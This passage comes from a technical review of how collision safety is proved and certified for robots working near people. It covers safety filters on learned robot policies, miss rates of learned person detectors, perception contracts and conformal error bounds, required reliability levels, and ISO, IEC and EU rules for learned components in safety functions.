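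Agarwal's filter reduced the share of episodes with a moving-hazard collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. An episode counted as a collision if the hazard moved more than 1 mm beyond its planned motion, even without a recorded contact. When only recorded contacts were counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

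Better perception would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved 30 cm away, the filter had a collision rate of 22.4% with its own cameras and 18.4% when Agarwal gave it the hazard's exact shape and motion. Besides accurate perception, the formal guarantee requires a stationary hazard, continuous control and a feasible command at all times, but the filter updates its commands 20 times a second and only approximates how the links move. When no command satisfies the constraints, the filter executes the policy's original command, which is the least safe of the fallbacks described here. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. Park and colleagues likewise describe their condition as a practical margin without a formal certificate, but their filter makes an emergency stop if it finds no safe command.

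X-Safe offers a statistical guarantee. It constructs a region of joint angles around the arm's current position and tests random samples from it. If the test succeeds, then with 99.5% confidence no more than 2% of the region's volume is in collision. For a sequence of eight actions, the confidence that all eight regions meet this limit drops to 96%. The formula behind the guarantee requires about 2,100 samples per region at these settings, but the study lists 1,024, so its experiments may not have had the full guarantee.

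The guarantee also describes the region as a whole, whereas the robot picks one point in it. The guarantee translates into a collision probability only if the policy's choices are spread evenly over the region, and they may not be if the policy keeps reaching past the same obstacle. In simulation, the results were much better than 2%. A Franka arm picking up a can among other objects was in collision in 31.3% of time steps without the filter and 0.04% with it. On a real arm, X-Safe prevented every collision in 25 runs with an obstacle that the unfiltered policy had hit every time. *X-Safe* leaves the handling of moving people to future work.

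### Learned barrier functions

All these filters calculate h from geometry. Researchers can also train a neural network to represent h, which is attractive when nobody can write down a suitable formula.

In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network as a barrier function, h, for mobile robots. They recorded about ten minutes of driving for each type of robot and 30 minutes of two people walking, then combined the recorded paths into examples of safe and unsafe encounters, counting anything closer than 0.7 m as unsafe. Training rewarded positive values of h in safe states and negative values in unsafe ones, and penalised violations of the barrier condition. In operation, the robot predicts the results of up to 35 combinations of speed and turning rate, discards those that lead to a negative h, and chooses the best of the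 rest for reaching its goal.

In tests with up to four robots and two pedestrians, the smallest reported distance was 0.71 m. The robots got their positions and those of the pedestrians from a motion-capture system, which a warehouse would not normally have.

These tests are encouraging, but nobody has proved that the network is a barrier function. That would require proof of three claims:

- The network's output is negative in every unsafe state.
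- In every state where the output is zero or positive, the robot has a command that satisfies the barrier condition.
- The motion model used in the condition covers what the real robot and the people around it can do.

Training penalises errors only at sampled states, so violations can remain between the samples. A verifier can rule them out with bound propagation, which calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output over a whole box of inputs. Verifying a barrier function also requires limits on the network's gradient, because the rate of change of h depends on that gradient. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies this technique to barrier functions, and *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) bases its verifier on the same family of methods.

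The warehouse network for pedestrians has nine inputs, so dividing each into ten parts would produce a billion boxes. Even checking every box would leave the third claim unproven. Farrell and colleagues also learned the robot's motion model from data, and their pedestrian network was trained only on half an hour of two people walking. The dL proof for mobile robots, by contrast, assumes only a maximum speed for people.

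*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes learned filters that take safety rules stated in words. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on grabbing and wiping tasks when the filters worked from images instead of exact obstacle positions.

A learned safety model may also recognise danger without being able to choose a safe action. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) had π0.5 propose 16 short movements at each decision and trained networks to predict which of them would break a safety rule. Given one dangerous and one harmless case from different situations, the best network ranked them correctly 86% of the time. When both movements started from the same situation, the networks were right only 55% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not given the proposed movement did just as well on the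 first task, so the networks had mainly learned to recognise dangerous situations.

Bolla used an exact copy of the simulator to test each movement in advance. This raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks. On one set of tasks, an error of about 3 mm in the objects' positions removed 70% of the gain. On the same tasks, in 43% of the cases where π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe. A filter that only chooses among the policy's own proposals therefore needs a separate fallback controller.

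### What filtering does to the policy

A policy learns from demonstrations in which nobody interferes with the robot. When a filter pushes the arm off its usual path, the camera images and joint angles may be unlike anything in the training data, and the policy's next commands become unreliable. The policy may also finish several actions before it reacts to the correction. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task in 21.9% of episodes when the filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm, up from 1.5%.

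Sometimes the filter and the policy work against each other indefinitely. In X-Safe's tests on a real arm, the fallback controller moved the arm away from an obstacle and the policy moved it back. But in simulation, replacing this fallback with a stop lowered task success from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

The closest safe command can cause the same problem, since it may hold the arm beside an obstacle without taking it around. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the barrier condition as a strict constraint but adds a preference for commands that follow a route past the obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead applies the constraints while the model is still generating its actions, and reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success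 on SafeLIBERO.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (November 2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They tested policies on a real Franka arm with two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. All policies shared 50 of these, and the other 150 were of one of three kinds: more of the usual direct movements, varied paths with no obstacle in the way, or movements that passed an obstacle on different sides. The table shows how often the robot completed its task without a collision, in 20 runs per entry. GR00T N1.5 is another vision-language-action model.

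| Model and task | Usual data, no filter | Usual data, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the policies trained on the usual data hit the obstacle in every run, although π0.5 still completed 30% of the sponge tasks and 45% of the drawer tasks. The filter prevented all the collisions but left π0.5 almost unable to finish either task. The varied demonstrations restored most of that ability, even when recorded without obstacles. This matters because a factory cannot record a demonstration for every object that might get in the robot's way.

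The π0.5 sponge policies still needed the filter after better training. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the share of runs without a collision fell from 100% to 80% for policies trained with varied paths and to 65% for those trained with avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50% and 35%, respectively. All 240 filtered runs in the table were free of collisions, but the obstacle never moved and the filter protected only the end of the arm.

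## When a learned component detects the people

The control methods in the preceding sections all take people's positions as input. The mobile-robot proof and SARA shield allow for a limited error in these positions, while many barrier filters use them as reported. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025), for example, describes constraints built directly from the head and hand positions that a stereo camera's body-tracking software reports. The software ignores anyone it detects with a confidence score below 52, so the filter has no constraint to enforce for that person.

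If a neural network locates the people, the collision-freedom theorem is still true, but most of the doubt about the robot's safety now concerns the assumption that the network's output is right.

### What a proof needs from the detector

The detector must miss nobody in the monitored zone, and both its position error and its delay must stay below known limits. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a worker who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, so that the gap closes at 2.6 m/s. Failures of the detector then have the following cost:

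| Failure | Extra separation needed |
|---|---|
| 100 ms more delay | 0.26 m |
| 0.1 m more position error | 0.10 m |
| Person missed for the whole approach | no distance is enough |

A detector for factory mobile robots in *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) takes 40 ms per image, which adds 0.10 m to the separation distance. Tracking software can add much more. The trackers in *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala, 2026) report a new person only after at least two matching detections. The test clips had three frames per second, so this rule adds at least a third of a second, or 0.87 m.

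A brief miss has the same effect as a delay. If a detector running at 25 frames per second misses a worker for five frames, the distance between worker and robot can shrink by 0.52 m before the robot gets a new position. A proof could therefore rely on a weaker requirement, such as that the detector never misses the same person for longer than 0.2 s. But if it misses someone for the whole approach, the robot keeps moving at full speed, whatever separation distance the designer chose.

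### No formula for a person

To prove that a detector misses nobody, a verifier would need a statement such as

`for every image x: if x shows a person in the zone, the detector reports a person`

The second half is easy to check from the network's output. The first half needs a formula that separates images of people from all other images, and nobody can write one, just as nobody can write an invariant over camera pixels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says that systems that rely on learned perception are hard to analyse because they lack such a specification.

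Local robustness proofs, such as those in the 2025 image-recognition benchmark, start from a single labelled image instead. They could show that a detector still finds the worker in that image if each pixel changes by at most, say, 2 brightness levels out of 255. That covers slight sensor noise or a slightly dimmer lamp, but not the same worker one step to the left. If the worker's overalls have a brightness of 40 and the wall behind has 200, shifting the worker by even one pixel changes the brightness along the outline by 160 levels.

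### How often detectors miss people

Without a proof, evidence has to come from measurements. Jayawickrama and colleagues mounted a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, on an overhead crane in an industrial workspace. They took networks developed for self-driving cars and trained them further on 29 labelled scans from the site. The 76 test scans showed ten people who had not appeared in training. The table gives the share of people the two best networks missed.

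| Horizontal distance from the sensor | VoxelNeXt | SECOND | VoxelNeXt, no extra training | SECOND, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 m | 3% | 17% | 52% | 71% |
| up to 2 m | 2% | 11% | 41% | 54% |
| up to 3 m | 13% | 12% | 49% | 43% |
| up to 5 m | 27% | 15% | 57% | 48% |

Training on even so few scans improved detection greatly, and more data would probably help further. But the results show that a detector's performance elsewhere is a poor guide to its performance at a new site. The test did not require precise positions, since a detection counted if it overlapped the person's true outline on the floor plan by at least 10%.

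Even if the next frame usually corrects a miss, a detector with a 15% miss rate per frame can miss a worker several frames in a row. If misses were independent and the detector ran at 25 frames per second, it would produce five misses in a row about six times an hour while a worker stayed in the zone. Real misses tend to last longer because their cause, such as a crouching posture, lasts longer than a frame.

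Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tested four learned methods for a station where an arm tightens screws on an engine block beside a worker. They compared the positions from a colour and depth camera with motion capture. Within 4 m of the camera, depth errors stayed below about 10 cm for methods that locate the whole body and were about 15 cm for those that locate body parts. Beyond 5 m, errors could exceed half a metre. The body-part methods had trouble with the outstretched arms of a seated person far from the camera. One whole-body method did not detect the person in certain poses.

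Bricher and Müller based their error limits on the mean error plus one standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, about one reading in six exceeds such a limit, so a proof cannot use it as the maximum error. They also tested the system with only one person and describe it as an uncertified feasibility study.

The near-field detector detects feet, tools and parts on the floor close to a mobile robot. It found more than 85% of the objects of every type in synthetic images, but real factory images served only as a further check.

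In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) measured failures to detect a person separately from errors in estimating the person's position. They placed simulated stationary robots in outdoor video of pedestrians filmed from above. Each robot was supposed to signal a stop when someone came within 0.5 m. The table shows how often it failed to do so while someone was that close, when people were located with the most accurate of three methods.

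| | Zara01 scene | Hotel scene |
|---|---|---|
| Missed danger, no safety margin | 56.7% | 77.5% |
| of which no position for the person | 33.0 points | 64.2 points |
| of which wrong position | 23.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Missed danger with a margin of two standard deviations | 37.9% | 65.2% |

The margin removed most of the failures caused by wrong positions. It could not prevent failures involving people without a position, and these make up 33.0 of the remaining 37.9 points in the first scene and nearly all the remaining failures in the second. The margin also caused more unnecessary stops. In the first scene, the share of stops that were justified fell from 64.5% to 27.3%.

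These miss rates are higher than a well-prepared factory system would have, because Taiwo and Ekechi used a general-purpose detector without training it on views from above. The margin would have the same effect in a factory, though, because the system can only add a margin around a person the detector has located.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces the missing definition of a person with a limit on the detector's errors. For each true state x, the contract specifies the set M(x) of readings that the detector may return. Engineers then prove that the robot is safe for every reading in M(x), and test separately whether the detector's actual readings fall within M(x).

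The stereo camera in the example at the start of this section has a quoted depth error of 1% up to 3 m and less than 5% up to 15 m. Written as a contract, this requires a reading between 1.98 m and 2.02 m for a person at 2 m, and between 9.5 m and 10.5 m for a person at 10 m. Because the limit depends on distance, the robot can work close to people without allowing for the half-metre error permitted at 10 m. The contract can also cover missed people by forbidding a "nobody there" reading whenever someone is in the monitored zone.

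*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes how to learn such contracts from data for aircraft that land using cameras. Because a real detector will sometimes break its contract, the method estimates conformance, the share of cases in which the reading lies in M(x). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of independent samples needed for this estimate:

`n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2·g²)`

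Here g is the largest acceptable amount by which the test result overstates the true conformance, and δ is the probability that the overstatement exceeds g. With both at 1%, the engineer needs about 23,000 samples. Reducing g to 0.1% increases this to 2.3 million samples. Testing on images from the day shift provides no such assurance for the night shift.

According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, researchers have used perception contracts to prove that a car with learned lane detection stays in its lane. Such a proof covers runs in which the detector satisfies the contract, and the test results indicate how often that is likely to happen.

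During operation, the robot must determine which true states could have produced its reading. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a model to calculate a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while a controller without them did not. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* proposes choosing the control action for the riskiest state in the set. If a mobile robot reads a distance of 4 m to a person and the error may be up to 5% of the true distance, the robot should act as if the person were 3.81 m away, the shortest distance that could have produced the reading.

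### What a 99% bound means

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It works with any detector and does not assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. For a probability of 1 − ε and n measured errors, the bound is the error at position

`(1 − ε)·(n + 1)`, rounded up

in the list sorted from smallest to largest.

Suppose an engineer compares a detector with motion capture at 199 randomly chosen moments, and the three largest errors are 12, 14 and 21 cm. The 99% bound is the error ranked 0.99 × 200 = 198th from the smallest, which is 14 cm. The error at a new moment will then be at most 14 cm with a probability of at least 99%, provided the new moment is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of people, movements and lighting. A 99.99% bound needs at least 9,999 measurements.

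If the engineer counts a missed person as an infinite error, a detector that misses 15% of people has no finite 99% error bound, because more than 1% of its errors are infinite.

Even a valid 99% bound is weak for a robot that relies on it continuously. At 25 readings per second, a detector produces 90,000 readings an hour, and about 900 of them may exceed the bound. If these failures were independent, the probability of ten seconds without one would be 8%.

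Correlation changes when failures happen, but not their average number. The 900 bad readings might all come from one 36-second period in which a worker kneels behind the engine block. Most ten-second periods then have no errors, but for 36 seconds the robot has no valid bound, and averaging successive readings won't help. The 99% is also an average over all situations. If workers kneel 5% of the time, the detector's error could exceed the bound in 20% of those readings and never otherwise, and the overall figure would still be 99%.

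Correlation also weakens the calibration data. A thousand consecutive frames of one person walking provide far less evidence than a thousand separate encounters.

### From an error bound to a failure rate

Thumm and colleagues connected learned motion predictions to SARA shield, used such bounds for the predictions, and estimated how often the whole system would fail. One network estimates the positions of 13 body joints from two camera images. A second uses the last 50 poses to predict ten future positions of each joint, with an uncertainty for each predicted position. Conformal calibration then turns each uncertainty into a sphere that should contain the joint with 99.99% probability.

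On the test data, 0.016% of joint positions lay outside their spheres, more than the intended 0.01%. The test data came from a different person than the calibration data, so the two sets may not have been fully exchangeable. Each prediction contains 130 spheres, and in 1.3% of predictions at least one sphere did not contain its joint position.

Most of these errors are harmless because the person is nowhere near the arm. To find out how many would matter, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated arm, 265 billion times in all. In four cases, the arm touched the person although the shield had ruled out contact. When they used the networks' own uncertainties without conformal calibration, this happened 24,722 times.

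The shield makes 900,000 checks an hour. Combining this with the two failure rates gives an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just below the limit of one per million hours that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. Successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so Thumm and colleagues measured how long failures persist and reduced the number of test samples they counted as independent.

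The result depends heavily on the simulated workplace, where the person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If someone worked in the robot's path all the time and the failure rate grew in proportion, the limit would be about 26 times higher, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so the calculation leaves out any second worker whom the cameras never detect.

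### Alarms for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution alarm warns that an input is unlike the training data, so the robot can slow down before it acts on a bad reading. Thumm and colleagues added one to each of their networks. The alarm for camera images distinguished people from tigers almost perfectly, but together the alarms caught only 2 of the 436 failed predictions in the main test.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found a similar weakness in alarms for person detection. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in a large collection of everyday photographs. They then used different alarms to reject images, with false alarms limited to 5%, and measured the share of people found in the remaining images. Three standard out-of-distribution methods raised this share only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Most misses evidently happened in images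 that these methods did not reject.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict the detector's misses. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision network and treats disagreement as a sign that the detector has missed someone. With this monitor, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. That is a clear improvement, but the detector still missed more than one person in seven without a warning. The photographs did not come from factories, so the monitor would need testing there too.

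False alarms are also a problem, because at 25 frames per second a 5% false-alarm rate means more than one false alarm every second. Thumm and colleagues avoided constant stops by substituting an earlier prediction after each alarm, but they did not calibrate their spheres for these reused predictions.

### Sensors that do not have to recognise people

A safety laser scanner stops or slows the robot when anything enters its zone, whether a person or a cardboard box. Similarly, the autonomous forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) groups LiDAR points into objects, tracks them, and stops if one of them might cross its path. Neither system has to recognise a pedestrian to stop for one, so the requirement is much easier to state and test. An engineer can place an object of a given size in the zone and check that the device responds.

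The International Electrotechnical Commission's specification IEC TS 61496-4-3 (IEC, 2022) covers stereo cameras that detect people or body parts in a safety-related system. Its tests include interfering light and backgrounds with repeating patterns, both of which can disturb the distance measurement. The working group behind it recommended independent expert review because the technology is complex. It considered such devices unsuitable for safety-related use without a high level of confidence.

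The specification does not cover moving installations, so a fixed camera above a robot cell can fall within its scope, but a camera on a mobile robot or an arm's wrist does not. It also excludes complex classification of the detected object, which includes much of what learned detectors are used for, such as distinguishing a hand from a workpiece. It refers to IEC TS 62998-1 for matters it does not cover.

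Parma and colleagues write that its publication has led manufacturers to offer certified real-time tracking of people. A buyer should check what such a certificate covers, because a controller like the one Parma and colleagues use needs the position, speed and acceleration of individual body points, and detecting that something is in a zone doesn't provide these. In their experiments, a stereo camera tracked the body, and a combined radar and camera sensor provided a second check on the operator's position.

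A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of people independently, both miss the same person in 1 in 10,000 cases. But if half of the camera's misses happen because a steel rack blocks its view, and the rack blocks the radar too, both fail in at least 1 in 200 cases.

### Should the safety function rely on a learned detector?

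The main argument for learned detection is that simpler sensors make robots slow. A laser scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a trolley, so the robot slows down for both. It also cannot distinguish a hand from a face, so where contact is allowed, the robot has to apply the strictest limit everywhere. In Bricher and Müller's screwing task, the best learned method shortened the working cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. Learned detection can also improve safety if it finds people in places other sensors do not cover.

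The argument against relying on a learned detector is that it can miss someone without any sign of trouble, and that its test results may not apply elsewhere. In the crane study, networks trained on road traffic missed about half the people within 5 m. New work clothes or a rearranged hall could also change the miss rate, and people might not notice until the next test.

Whether the proof relies on the network depends on what the network is allowed to change. Suppose a certified scanner detects an object 1 m away, and the separation formula limits the robot to 0.56 m/s. If the network can only reduce this speed, it can miss everyone without invalidating the proof, which relies on the scanner alone. If the network can instead classify the object as a trolley and raise the speed to 1 m/s, the proof depends on that classification. If the object is actually a worker bending down, the robot would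 need 1.48 m to stop safely but has only 1 m.

The time saved in the screwing task came from this second kind of authority, because the network's output determined when the robot could move fast. A designer who wants the same gain at a given station needs an upper bound on how often the network there misses a worker for an entire approach. None of the industrial studies described here provides such a bound.

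## Risk assessment, standards and law

In the EU and the United States, the companies that build, install and operate a robot, rather than a government official, usually decide whether the evidence about it is good enough for it to start work. They assess the robot's risks, reduce them and keep records, which an inspector or a court may ask to see after an accident.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 2 of the revised standard ISO 10218, addresses several parties. The maker supplies the robot, which counts as partly completed machinery because it has no tool or task yet. The integrator combines it with a gripper, a program, workpieces and guards to form a robot application. The user operates and maintains the application. A car plant that installs its own robot arms is both integrator and user.

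The risk assessment covers the whole application because the same arm can be harmless in one cell and dangerous in another. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The box makes a collision proof harder than the bolt does because it takes up more space.

### Required reliability levels

The integrator looks for hazards in every phase of the robot's life, from installation to repair, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. They then reduce the risks in a fixed order of preference: safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Rerouting a walkway away from a carrier's lane is a design change, a safety filter is a protective device, and a warning painted on the floor is information. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety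 and AI Systems* (2024) takes this order from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software. The document is an identical edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and safety functions.

A protective measure that depends on the control system is a safety function and needs a reliability level. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related control systems of machines, gives a method for choosing that level. The integrator asks whether an injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. For a heavy carrier in a busy aisle, the method gives performance level d if people can usually step aside, and level e if racks on both sides leave them no room to do so.

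| Performance level (ISO 13849) | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to less than one in | Safety integrity level (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | 3 |

A dangerous failure is the loss of the safety function, which causes injury only if a person is in the way at the time. At the upper limit of level d, a fleet of 1,000 carriers that each run 4,000 hours a year would have four such failures a year. The level also depends on how the system is built. Designers often reach level d with two channels, so that a single fault does not disable the safety function.

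### Where a proof fits, and where a failure rate is needed

Engineers distinguish random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks, from systematic failures, which come from design mistakes. A collision proof deals with systematic failures. It can show that a braking rule never lets the robot move too fast, but it cannot make the relay more reliable. If a proved monitor runs on a computer that fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours, the safety function's dangerous failure rate is 100 times the limit for performance level d.

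When a safety function needs all of its parts to work, their failure rates add up. Suppose a carrier's scanner fails dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, its computer 1 × 10⁻⁷ times and its brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷ times. The total of 6 × 10⁻⁷ is within level d. A cheaper scanner with a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ would raise the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for level d, even though the proof would still be correct.

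The decision to run the carrier therefore needs several kinds of evidence:

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the distance condition sufficient in every permitted state? | collision proof |
| Does the installed program calculate that condition? | verified compilation, or code review and testing |
| How often do the scanner, computer and brakes fail dangerously? | failure rates of the parts, redundancy and fault detection |
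| Does this carrier stop within the distance the model assumes? | repeated stopping tests on site |
| How often does a learned detector miss a person? | tests on a large set of images or encounters |

The last two rows follow a distinction in TR 5469. To validate a stopping function, engineers can repeat the stop on site and check statistically that the results stay within a limit. A function that detects people needs a large test database, and the target failure rate determines the database's size. Where no absolute proof is possible, TR 5469 recommends deriving an acceptable failure rate from the goal for the whole system and justifying that rate.

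A single robot would have to run for three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in a million hours. This is impractical, so engineers calculate hardware failure rates from data about the parts. For their learned motion predictions, Thumm and colleagues combined measured errors with billions of simulated encounters.

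A proof can count towards the required safety integrity level. IEC 61508 lists formal proof among techniques for verifying software and recommends it more strongly at higher levels. But the level applies to the whole safety function, so a proof about the braking rule has to appear alongside a hardware reliability calculation.

Before handover, the integrator validates the finished application. According to ISO, this validation includes the guards, the protective devices and the parameter settings of the safety functions. Checking the settings matters even when the software has been proved correct, because a correct formula with a wrong braking value produces a wrong distance.

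### Current standards for robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition and incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, including its treatment of separation distances and contact limits. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, a light arm sold for work beside people becomes unsuitable for that work if the integrator attaches a blade.

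Parts 1 and 2 of the US national standard R15.06, published by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3, 2025), contain the same requirements. Part 3 covers the user's duties. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) dates the complete three-part edition to 29 October 2025. These standards are voluntary. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, has no regulation specific to robots and relies on employers' general duties and on rules for machinery.

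The R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots in the same way. ANSI describes Part 1 as the requirements for manufacturers and Part 2 as those for particular applications and fleets. A3 (2026) completed the series on 23 April 2026 by publishing Part 3, which is for users. Part 3 emphasises risk assessment and the management of changes to the robot application and the place where it operates. A carrier whose proof assumes a clear view at the end of a rack needs such change management, because a warehouse manager can invalidate the assumption by moving a pallet.

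The international standard ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. ISO still lists a standard for other industrial mobile robots as a working draft.

Legged and humanoid robots have no finished standard of their own. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was in committee-draft consultation in June 2026. The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs or wheels, but excludes those whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A second part will cover how to integrate these robots into applications.

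The stopping proofs assume that a robot can brake to a halt and stay there, as a wheeled carrier or fixed arm can. A humanoid may fall over if it loses power, and one that is 1.7 m tall could hit someone standing 1.5 m away without taking a step. A proof for a humanoid would have to include the space into which it can fall, and the robot's fallback would need to bring it to a stable posture while the motors still work.

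### Learned components in safety functions

According to TR 5469, established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. The report therefore gives an example classification based on what the AI does and how well engineers can verify it. The usage levels in the table are from TR 5469, and the factory examples illustrate them.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Factory example |
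|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of a safety-related system and able to make automated decisions | a person detector that lets the robot speed up |
| A2 | part of such a system, without automated decisions | a network that reports signs of brake wear to a technician |
| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | a tool that generates code for the safety filter |
| B2 | used only in development, without automated decisions | a tool that suggests test cases |
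| C | outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | a learned controller that makes the safety filter intervene more often |
| D | no effect on the safety function, because of sufficient separation and control | a network on a separate computer that counts finished parts |

The other half of the classification has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, but these can reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no sufficient methods were known when the report appeared. A neural network can contain parts from different classes. In the report, ordinary software libraries are in Class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

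A large robot policy such as a vision-language-action model probably belongs to Class III, because nobody can write down or verify everything it should do. According to the report, no suitable set of requirements is known for Class III at any level from A1 to C. That leaves only level D, where the model cannot affect the safety function even indirectly.

A designer could argue that a safety filter puts the policy at level D if the filter's proof holds whatever the policy proposes. Such a filter would run on separate hardware, check every command and brake if no command arrived in time. The policy would also have to be unable to slow down the filter's computer, alter its measurements or change which objects it treats as obstacles. The attention-guided filter by Park and colleagues lets the policy influence which objects count as obstacles, because it exempts the object π0.5 appears to be reaching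 for.

TR 5469 describes several of the architectures covered earlier, including a conventional backup controller, a supervisor that limits the AI's actions, and barrier functions. It warns that crude limits can make a learned controller behave just like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using a learned controller. It allows learning during operation only at level D, so a person detector in a safety function would have to keep the weights it had when engineers tested it.

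The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is intended to add them. *Artificial intelligence*, a page on Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and for AI used in development. Engineers will have to apply these alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series jointly. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application, and the vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A separate draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation for verifying and validating AI systems.

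### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer of such a safety component cannot certify it alone and needs an independent conformity assessment body. If the learned safety system is built into a machine and not sold separately, the independent assessment covers only that system.

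The wording is unclear on whether the rule applies to a network that is trained before delivery and never changes afterwards. It could be read to apply because the network's behaviour evolved through learning, or not to apply because frozen weights no longer evolve. The interpretation could determine whether a manufacturer of person detectors must have an outside body examine the product.

The Regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A proved control envelope would be suitable evidence for the movement part of this requirement. The manufacturer would still have to show that the real machine conforms to the envelope and that its sensors work.

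Originally, a robot with a high-risk AI system could fall under the detailed requirements of both the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moves machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

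EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements apply from January 2027. The amendment does not postpone the independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions.

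The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The European Union states that AI intended only for purposes such as convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. A learned controller that only makes an arm faster therefore doesn't meet the first criterion, but it could still meet the second if a bad command could hurt someone. A manufacturer with an independent filter could cite the filter's collision proof to argue that the controller's failure alone endangers nobody, and that the controller is therefore not a safety component.

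### Injuries outside the proof

A proof that covers only normal operation can leave out many fatal accidents. Layne (2023), in *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, 83% of them involving stationary robots. In 78% of cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance.

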